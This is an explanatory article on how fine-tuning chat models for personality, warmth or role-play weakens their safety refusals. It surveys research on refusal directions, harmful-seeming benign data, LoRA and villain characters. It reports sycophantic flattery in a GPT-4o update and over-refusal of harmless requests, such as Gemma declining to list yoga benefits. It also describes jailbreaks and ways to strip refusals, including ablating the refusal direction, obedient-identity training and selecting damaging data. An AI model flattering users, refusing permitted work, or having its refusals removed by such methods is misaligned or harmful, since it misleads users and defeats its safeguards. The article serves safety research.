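# How retuning a language model for personality can weaken its safety

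## Refusals, personality and what counts as a safety regression

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained to converse and act as a useful assistant. Part of that training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. Developers usually train the finished model further to make it warmer, funnier, better liked or more convincing as a character, and this can change how safely it behaves as well as how it sounds. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

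Such updates are routine. OpenAI made five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In June 2026 it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to be "more fun to talk to" (Gangwar, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, 2026). In August it released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats only and did not change the version used in its work and coding products. It released a chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol in November (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026).

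### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue a set of bomb-making instructions about as readily as a recipe or a quarrel, and it does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them.

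Everything after that is post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to prompts, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The final behaviour depends on how much each signal counts relative to the others, so adding a new signal can reduce the influence of the old ones even if nobody changes them.

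Refusals come from post-training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, describes a model that answers harmful requests before safety training and declines them afterward, often along with harmless requests that look similar. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that refusal habits stay fairly stable within a model family from one generation to the next. They suggest that post-training shapes those habits more than a network's architecture does, but they had too few generations per family for the differences between families to reach statistical significance.

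### What a later round of training changes

The weights that produce a model's refusals also produce its facts, its grammar and its tone. A developer who trains for tone adjusts those same weights. (Many products also put separate filters around the model, and retuning leaves the filters alone.)

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, use a standard piece of theory that makes the effect easier to see. It treats any fine-tuning as a search for higher reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best solution to that problem is:

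new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a possible response, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, while Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the old model's probabilities for each response. In an invented example, the old model declines a harmful request 98% of the time, odds of 49 to 1. The new reward favours playful writing and gives a playful harmful answer 2β more than a flat refusal. The odds of refusal fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the refusal rate drops to roughly 87%, although nobody rewarded harm. Only tests of the retuned model, not the formula, can show whether a reward learned on harmless conversations carries over to harmful requests in this way.

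Many developers retune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8, where the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning adjusts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used rank 8 to make four open models friendlier. For GPT-4o, they used OpenAI's service, which updates all the weights. A model's refusals can change even when W is fixed, because the model computes with the sum of W and the added product. Removing the added matrices restores the original model.

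### Four ways to change a personality

Persona training changes how an assistant communicates (its warmth, humour or directness) while it remains an assistant. Developers do this partly because users complain. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a release announcement, says the previous model could come across as "cringe" and promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Other developers are building companionship or counselling products, where a friendly manner is much of what they sell.

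Role-play fine-tuning goes further and trains the model to speak and act as a particular real or fictional character. Developers use it to make games, stories and companion apps more immersive. Zhao and colleagues scored role-play by its overlap with reference answers. Simply describing the character in an instruction raised the score from 19.62 to 21.49, while fine-tuning raised it to 27.32.

Training on user approval turns users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, into a reward signal. The developer doesn't specify a personality, and the model drifts towards whatever answers users approve of. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI found that user feedback can also favour more agreeable answers.

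The easiest way to give a model a personality without training is to use a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. The developer can use it to request a warm manner or a pirate's voice. It takes effect at once, can differ between products, and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can still affect safety. When Ibrahim and colleagues requested warmth in a system prompt, some models became less accurate, though the loss was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues used a system prompt containing unsafe guidelines to reduce a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 91.40% to 63.30%.

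Commercial updates often mix these methods. OpenAI describes testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in a single model. This makes it hard for outsiders to attribute a change in safety to any one of them.

### Three properties that can move separately

"Safety" here covers three things. One is refusing harmful requests, which most people have in mind and the older benchmarks measure.

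Another is staying accurate when the user is wrong. If someone asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London, the model has to correct them; a refusal would be useless. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

The third is responding safely to people in distress or at risk of dependence. A lonely user who says that a chatbot is the only friend they need hasn't asked for anything forbidden, and a polite reply can still be a bad one. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot and output that encourages it. These problems can build up over a long conversation, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's safety tests, includes simulated conversations that adapt to the model's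 replies. It reports the share of those replies that stay within policy.

A good result on one property is weak evidence of good results on others. The friendlier models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained declined harmful requests about as often as the originals, but were on average 7.43 percentage points more likely to answer a factual question wrongly. Scores on closely related tests can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI's emotional reliance score improved from 0.952 to 0.992, while its mental health score fell from 1.000 to 0.985.

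### Measuring a loss of safety

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate, which some papers call the jailbreak rate, is the share that it answers harmfully. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by steering the user towards help. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore classify every response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

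It can be hard to tell whether a response counts as a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a response that declined to name a drug dose for injection but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures, including ones that discouraged drug use. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models to judge the responses in their audit and found that measurements of needless refusals were highly stable, while judgments of harmful answers varied substantially. A small change in an attack success rate may therefore be partly due to the grader.

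A safety regression occurs when a new model version measures worse on a safety property than the version it was made from or replaces. For example, Zhao and colleagues started from a model that refused 98.46% of harmful requests, and the 95 role-play models they fine-tuned from it refused 74.78% on average.

- In percentage points, the fall is 98.46 − 74.78 = 23.68.
- In relative terms, it is 23.68 ÷ 98.46 = 24.05%.

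The paper reports the relative drop in the refusal rate, which readers could easily mistake for a drop in percentage points. Neither figure shows how much more often the models failed to refuse. That rate rose about sixteenfold, from 1.54% to 25.22%. Of the benchmark's 520 requests, the original model failed to refuse 8 and the average role-play model about 131.

A comparison also has to test both models under the same conditions. With no system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, against 96.94% for its predecessor, Fable 5. In Anthropic's own app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figures were 99.53% and 99.54%. Safety therefore regressed by more than two percentage points for businesses that use the model without a system prompt, but there was almost no regression for people using the app.

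### When fewer refusals are an improvement

Safety training tends to make models refuse some requests they could answer safely. This is called over-refusal, and developers try to remove it. For example, a model may refuse to answer "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program, because of the words "kill" and "python". OpenAI describes a user who wanted trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with a long account of what it could not help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and started on the physics. An update like that lowers the number of refusals by design.

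For this reason, a tester has to score harmful and harmless requests separately. Suppose a test contains 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones, and a developer uses it to compare an old model with two possible replacements.

| | Old model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined (of 200) | 190 | 190 | 126 |
| Harmless requests declined (of 800) | 80 | 16 | 80 |
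| All refusals (of 1,000) | 270 | 206 | 206 |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Total refusals fall from 27% to 20.6% in both versions, but version A is as safe as the old model on this test and more useful, while version B has a serious safety regression. The total refusal rate is therefore not enough to distinguish them.

Real models vary just as widely. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often models refuse harmless requests (the over-refusal rate) and how often they answer harmful ones unsafely (the harmful compliance rate). The two rates were almost uncorrelated across 21 models (r = −0.032). Airavata, a model made for Indian users, declined 40.70% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still answered 11.70% of harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%, so a model can do well on both. But these figures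 compare different models, and a single model may behave differently when it is retuned. Anthropic found, for example, that when its coding tool received cybersecurity requests, Claude Sonnet 5 declined malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more.

The same release can also correct one problem and make another worse. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-5.3 Instant, the update that fixed the archery answer, scored worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on tests covering self-harm and sexual content that its policy forbids. OpenAI had built those tests from difficult cases. When it tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it said it would investigate the disparity.

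## Why fine-tuning of any kind can weaken refusals

Developers fine-tune models for many purposes besides personality, such as summarising documents, writing database queries or solving maths problems. Fine-tuning for any of these purposes can weaken refusals, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Some of the weakening that seems to come from making a model friendlier may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

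### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has downloadable weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, a strict kind of attack success rate.

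The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second consisted of ten short conversations that contained no toxic content but gave the model a new identity defined by obedience. The third was ordinary instruction data: Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday tasks with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images.

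| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Explicitly harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-changing (10 passes) | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | thousands | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | thousands | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
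| LLaVA-Instruct | thousands | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on the same ten examples took five weight updates.

The identity-changing data comes closest to personality training. The original models often still refused harmful requests when given only the system prompt describing the new identity. After training on ten conversations, they mostly complied. But this test did not isolate the effect of personality. The new identity was obedient, the conversations taught the model to begin its answers by agreeing, and the test requests addressed it by its new name, none of which is part of teaching a model to talk like a pirate, for example.

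Ordinary data did less damage, but it is what a well-meaning developer would use. Fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests. Larger learning rates, which make each update bigger, and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness might make it less likely to refuse, but they did not test either idea.

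### Refusals depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes little in the model's behaviour beyond these openings.

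"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports two tests of how the first few tokens of an answer affect whether a model refuses. In the first, the researchers took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, presumably because people who begin a sentence that way seldom go on to help. In the second, they started the safety-trained model's answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40.

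To see where the two versions differ, they computed the KL divergence separately at each position k in a harmful answer:

D(k) = KL( chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the answer so far, and the two distributions are the chat and base models' probabilities for the next token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

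This suggests how harmless data can do damage. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss that adds up over the tokens of each example answer:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The lower the probability a model gives a token in the training data, the more that token adds to the loss and the harder training pushes to raise that probability. Chat models have learned to begin ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many datasets go straight to the answer. Suppose, for example, that the model gives the dataset's first word a probability of 0.1% and a typical later word 80%. The first word adds 6.9 to the loss and the later one 0.22. Training therefore concentrates on how answers begin, which is also where refusals occur. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these large corrections to ordinary openings also change refusals.

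Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten updates, but after more than 600 updates the rate had reached only 25.5%. In another pair of runs on the same data, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates led to a final attack success rate of 3.8%, compared with 23.4% when training started at the full rate. Since the data was identical, the abrupt early updates must account for most of that damage.

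Harmless data did not always have this effect, even in the same set of experiments. Training on maths problems raised Llama's rate to only 3.3%. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B went from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on the dialogue summaries that had raised Llama's rate so much, although the researchers used a quarter of Llama's learning rate.

### A direction that controls refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusals inside the network. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. It can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and subtracted one average from the other:

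r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The result is a direction, r, in the space of a model's activations. When the researchers erased the part of each activation that lay along r, the models' refusal rates on 100 harmful requests fell sharply. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. The researchers changed the activations instead of just observing them, so the experiment shows that r helps to cause refusals.

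Later work has found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to those for tasks beyond the model's ability. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, describes earlier work that found families of directions that can control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

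If refusals depend on so small a part of a model's activity, ordinary training might disturb it by accident. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on a mixture of logic problems and general conversation, recomputed the refusal direction at intervals and compared it with the original:

cos θ = (r_before · r_after) ÷ (‖r_before‖ ‖r_after‖)

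A value of 1 means the direction has not moved, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees. The direction drifted in every model, fastest during the first pass through the data and strongly in the layers nearest the output. Penalising the drift during training also reduced harmful answers, which is better evidence that the drift matters than the drift alone.

The same damage can occur in another way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out that the region of activation space associated with refusal may stay the same while harmful requests stop producing activations within it. Du and colleagues' cosine similarity would not detect that, because it compares directions, not how strongly a request activates them.

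### Which harmless examples do the damage

So far the data has hardly mattered, except for how it begins. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples are worse than others. Their method rests on a standard approximation. Suppose training takes one small step on a harmless example z, with learning rate η. The loss on a harmful example h then falls by about

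η ⟨∇loss(z), ∇loss(h)⟩

Each gradient ∇ describes how the loss on that example changes with each weight, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradients point the same way, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely. He and colleagues ranked examples by this overlap with a few harmful answers, minus the overlap with safe answers to the same requests. In a simpler version, they looked for harmless examples whose activations resembled those of harmful ones.

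They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose attack success rate started at 0%, on 100 examples at a time. Random Alpaca examples raised the rate to 13.0% on average, while examples with similar activations raised it to 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% from 100 explicitly harmful examples. With Dolly, the gradient method gave 53.3%, compared with 8.2% for random examples. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced only 3.8%. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. Those are features of format as much as content, so a developer could change them while thinking only about style.

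These figures do not fully apply to newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B with LoRA and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one benchmark, average scores were 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, 1.00 to 1.26 after the identity-changing data from 2023, and 1.04 to 1.59 after He and colleagues' selected examples. Explicitly harmful data still raised every model's average above 4.5.

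Wang, Hu and colleagues did find harmless data that weakened these models' refusals. The data consisted of ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests that the model at first tended to refuse. Training on it raised their harm scores to between 2.08 and 2.82, although a content filter flagged none of the examples. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the answers the same and varied how often the model initially refused the requests. As that rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. They conclude that the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and that this change can spread to harmful requests. It spread very little when the model could fit the training examples with a narrow rule.

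Developers who want to reduce over-refusal may collect harmless requests that the old model declined and train the new one to answer them. If Wang, Hu and colleagues are right, this training risks weakening the model's refusals of harmful requests, for reasons that have little to do with tone. To try to reduce that risk, developers can add harmful requests paired with refusals, which Wang, Hu and colleagues left out of their dataset.

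### Safety routing and the size of the update

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, a 2026 paper by Guo, Chen and colleagues, challenged the view that unusual examples are mainly to blame for weakened refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random Alpaca examples, adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, and measured attack success rates on the benchmark that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023.

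| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.20% | 75.40% | 2.40% | 71.20% | 44.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.27% | 63.60% | 4.50% | 57.88% | 9.09% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary examples ruined both models' refusals when all the weights could change, but did no harm when only the LoRA matrices could. LoRA's protection weakened with more data, especially for Llama. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety helped only partly. In one comparison, attacks on Llama succeeded 52.70% of the time with those examples and 76.20% with random ones. The choice of data affected how much safety was lost, but safety was lost even when the examples weren't chosen to be bad.

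Guo and colleagues explain this as a failure of routing. In their account, a model learns to recognise harmful content while it is learning to predict text, and safety training builds a path from that recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning disrupts the end of the path, near the model's output, and leaves the recognition in place. To measure how easily small changes could disrupt refusals, they used a matrix known as the Fisher information:

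F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ, with gᵢ = ∇ log p(refusal | xᵢ)

Each gᵢ describes how the probability of refusing request xᵢ responds to changes in the weights. The largest eigenvalue of F measures the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. In a version of Llama given extra safety training, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. The equivalent figure for a model trained to answer science questions rose 1.2-fold.

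They also translated the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then subtracted the highest score for a compliant word from the highest score for a refusal word. In the safe model, this margin became positive near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin. However, the final activation almost completely determines the next word, so copying it was bound to restore most of the margin, and the result does not show that the problem began in the last layer.

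The recovery experiments are better evidence that the model can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that had lost that ability would be unlikely to regain it from ten examples. Guo and colleagues also began the model's answers with a refusal phrase, which cut the rate from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version with the most safety training. They take this as further evidence that the ability survived. But Qi and colleagues (2024) had already found nearly the same result in a base model with no safety training, so it may only show that models tend to finish a refusal once they have started one.

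The training in these experiments also hurt the models' general performance. Updating all the weights on just 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.64% to 55.01%, and Qwen's from 74.25% to 69.69%. Refusals weakened most, but a developer running ordinary quality checks on the Llama model would have noticed that something was wrong.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights throughout training instead of comparing the start with the end. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The change in weights from the original to each copy gave them a danger direction and a safety direction. They then measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights along each:

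p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V̂⟩

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, θₜ is the set after t updates, and V̂ is one of the two directions, scaled to length one. When Qwen3-8B was trained with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while its safety score from an automated grader fell from about 5 to below 1.

As the weights moved the first 6 units in the danger direction, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed, but the score dropped sharply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that a model tolerates a certain amount of drift and fails quickly beyond that. This would help to explain why LoRA protects a model better when it is fine-tuned on 100 examples than on 5,000.

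Still, some of the movement in the danger direction may reflect the training method rather than a loss of safety. The researchers derived that direction by training a model to imitate answers, which ordinary fine-tuning also does, and derived the safety direction by a different method. The danger direction does capture something relevant to safety, because deliberately moving the weights that way made the model less safe.

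Drift explains why refusals are lost better than it explains why they recover so quickly. If the weights have moved far, ten examples seem too few to bring them back. The model may have only just left the safe region, or a small correction near the output may be enough. Guo and colleagues propose something close to the second explanation, which can be true alongside drift. Drift may build up across the network, with refusals failing first because the path that produces them is fragile.

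### Recognising harm without refusing

Models that take speech as input offer another way to separate recognition from refusal. An encoder turns sound into activations that a language model can use, and developers commonly keep the encoder fixed during fine-tuning. Any loss of refusals must then come from changes to the later parts of the model. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers.

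The study's largest effect was in Kimi-Audio. Training it on the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests raised its attack success rate on one benchmark from 4.62% to 87.12%, while training it on a random quarter raised the rate to just 5.38%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on recordings that sounded like the harmful ones did more damage than training on recordings with similar meanings (23.46% against 9.42%). This might suggest that the manner of speaking can matter as well as the words. However, a single speech synthesiser produced all the harmful test recordings, so the selection may partly have picked out voices that sounded synthetic.

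Roh and colleagues measured activity along a refusal direction in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, defining the direction much as Arditi and colleagues had. After fine-tuning on speech, this activity fell sharply in the later layers, and it fell further in models that complied more. They conclude that the models still detected harmful content but had stopped refusing it. Their strongest evidence is that a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought attack success rates on that benchmark close to zero. A model that could no longer distinguish harmful requests could not have followed the instruction. The fixed encoder alone would not prove their conclusion, since it only guarantees that the same information reaches the language model. The internal measurement is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model had complied with only one of the 520 requests, so the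 researchers had to define the refusal direction by comparing 519 refusals with that single answer.

Roh and colleagues believe that text models are different and lose both their recognition of harm and their refusals, because fine-tuning overwrites the weights that the two share. But in the text models that Guo and colleagues studied, the refusal signal survived and a handful of examples restored refusals. The sources that Roh and colleagues cite for their claim, Qi and colleagues (2023) and He and colleagues, mainly measured whether models gave harmful answers, which doesn't show whether the models still recognised the harm. The evidence therefore suggests that text models still recognise harm after fine-tuning, at least after short training runs.

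### Is a change of style enough?

The explanations overlap, but they give different advice to someone who wants a friendlier model and has harmless data to train it on.

| Explanation | Would a change of style alone weaken refusals? | Does it explain quick recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sits in the first few tokens | Yes, if answers begin differently and the early updates are large | Yes, since only the openings need repair |
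| The refusal direction drifts | Only if learning the style disturbs that direction | Partly, if the drift is small |
| Some examples resemble harmful ones | Only if the style brings in such examples, for instance many lists | No |
| The model learns to answer what it refused | No, unless the old model refused the training requests | No |
| Routing near the output breaks | Yes, if the update is large, but so would any other training | Yes |
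| Weights drift towards danger | Yes, if training goes on long enough, but so would any other training | Not by itself |

Only the first explanation gives style a special role. A warm or in-character reply often differs most from the old model's reply in its opening words, so the simplest version of this explanation predicts that training for warmth will weaken refusals. But refusals held up in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth. All of these models except GPT-4o were trained with LoRA, which the routing and drift accounts would also predict does less damage. Under the refusal-direction account, warmth is risky if its direction inside the model overlaps with the direction for compliance, which has to be measured.

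The evidence that the size of the update matters is stronger, because researchers varied it while holding the data fixed. Starting the training gradually cut the damage from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries by more than four-fifths, and switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA eliminated the damage from 100 Alpaca examples. The evidence that the particular data matters is nearly as good, since two teams, He and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues, each got very different results from harmless datasets of the same size. None of these experiments changed only the style of the answers. The closest, the obedient identity of 2023, changed both how the model spoke and what it was supposed to do. The same problem arises when developers train a model to play a villain.

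## Training a model to play a character

A model trained to speak as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, learns what Gaston would say as well as how he would say it. Few fictional characters talk like a cautious assistant, and some enjoy hurting people. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but role-play fine-tuning could also weaken them by teaching the model a character who has no reason to refuse.

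### Ninety-five characters

Zhao and colleagues trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on a different character from RoleBench, a collection of questions with answers in the characters' voices. Some of the questions are general and others concern the character's own life. On average, the copies played their characters better than the original model did but refused 74.78% of harmful requests, compared with 98.46% for the original.

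Zhao and colleagues trained each copy on its data once, cutting answers off at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. Short replies in character begin very differently from an assistant's usual ones. If safety depends on the first few tokens, this difference alone could weaken refusals, whatever the character's morals. They did not train a control copy to answer the same questions in an ordinary assistant's voice, so we cannot tell how much of the average fall in safety came from the characters and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

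Refusal was also the only safety measure. GPT-4o classified each answer by whether it explicitly rejected the question, which doesn't separate harmful instructions from other answers that fail to refuse. When a user asked how to make bullets for a 3D-printed carbon-fibre gun, the model trained as Stephen Hawking said carbon fibre was unsuitable for bullets and recommended steel. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, the Gaston model laughed and boasted about its own drinking. Neither answer is a refusal, and neither is much practical help to someone planning harm. The original model answered the bleach question with a long warning but never declined to answer, so a grader who followed the instruction literally would have counted that as a non-refusal too. Some of the lost refusals were probably replaced by jokes and evasions, which are bad answers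 but less dangerous than working instructions.

### Qwen, Gemma and the jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues then picked ten characters and trained three models on each, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. They tested the resulting models on three sets of plain harmful requests and on five jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or wrap it in text designed to defeat refusals.

| Model | Training | Plain harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
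|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | All weights | 95.06% → 72.97% | 78.80% → 46.10% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | LoRA | 95.06% → 83.32% | 78.80% → 73.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 94.31% → 81.31% | 45.60% → 47.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 94.31% → 82.96% | 45.60% → 52.30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All weights | 98.10% → 91.44% | 30.40% → 33.94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 98.10% → 85.69% | 30.40% → 25.96% |

(The paper prints 35.94% for Gemma's jailbreak average after full training, but the five results behind it average 33.94%.)

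Refusals of plain requests fell in all six cases. LoRA made the drop smaller for LLaMA, changed it little for Qwen and made it larger for Gemma. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Average resistance to jailbreaks held steady or improved in three of the six cases, but resistance to individual attacks sometimes rose or fell sharply. After full training, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 47% to 65.7% against AutoDAN, which automatically generates fluent attack prompts, but fell from 92% to 68.2% against AIM, a prompt that tells the model to act as an amoral Machiavellian. LLaMA's refusal rate against AIM fell from 100% to 53.2%. AIM is itself a request to play a character, so it is unsurprising that it worked better on models trained to play one.

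Gemma's average improved only because of Cipher, an attack that encodes the harmful request. Gemma's refusals of Cipher rose from 25% to 77.5%, and without Cipher its average would have fallen from 31.75% to 23.05%. Zhao and colleagues think that role-play training made the models worse at reading encoded text. That would make Gemma safer against this attack only because it had lost a skill. The explanation doesn't fit LLaMA, whose refusals of Cipher fell from 75% to 48.8%.

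### Why villains cost more

The loss of safety varied widely among the ten characters. After training, LLaMA refused 94.0% of harmful requests as Queen Catherine and 88.9% as Stephen Hawking, but only 44.7% as Gaston and 23.5% as Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films.

Zhao and colleagues themselves sorted RoleBench's characters into mainly positive, mainly negative and hard to classify, then randomly drew four positive, four negative and two hard-to-classify characters. They acknowledge that the sorting is subjective, and some of it is debatable. Dr Frank-N-Furter of *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* counts as negative, while Caesar, who leads an ape rebellion against humans, counts as positive. Four villains are too few to estimate how much playing a villain weakens safety in general. But the Krueger and Queen Catherine models differ by 70.5 percentage points,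 even though they started from the same model and went through the same procedure. Ordinary fine-tuning damage can hardly explain a gap that size, so this comparison is better evidence that character matters than the average over all 95 models.

To find out what in the data was responsible, the researchers compared two probabilities for each training answer y to a question x:

p(y | x, character description) and p(y | x, character description + unsafe instructions)

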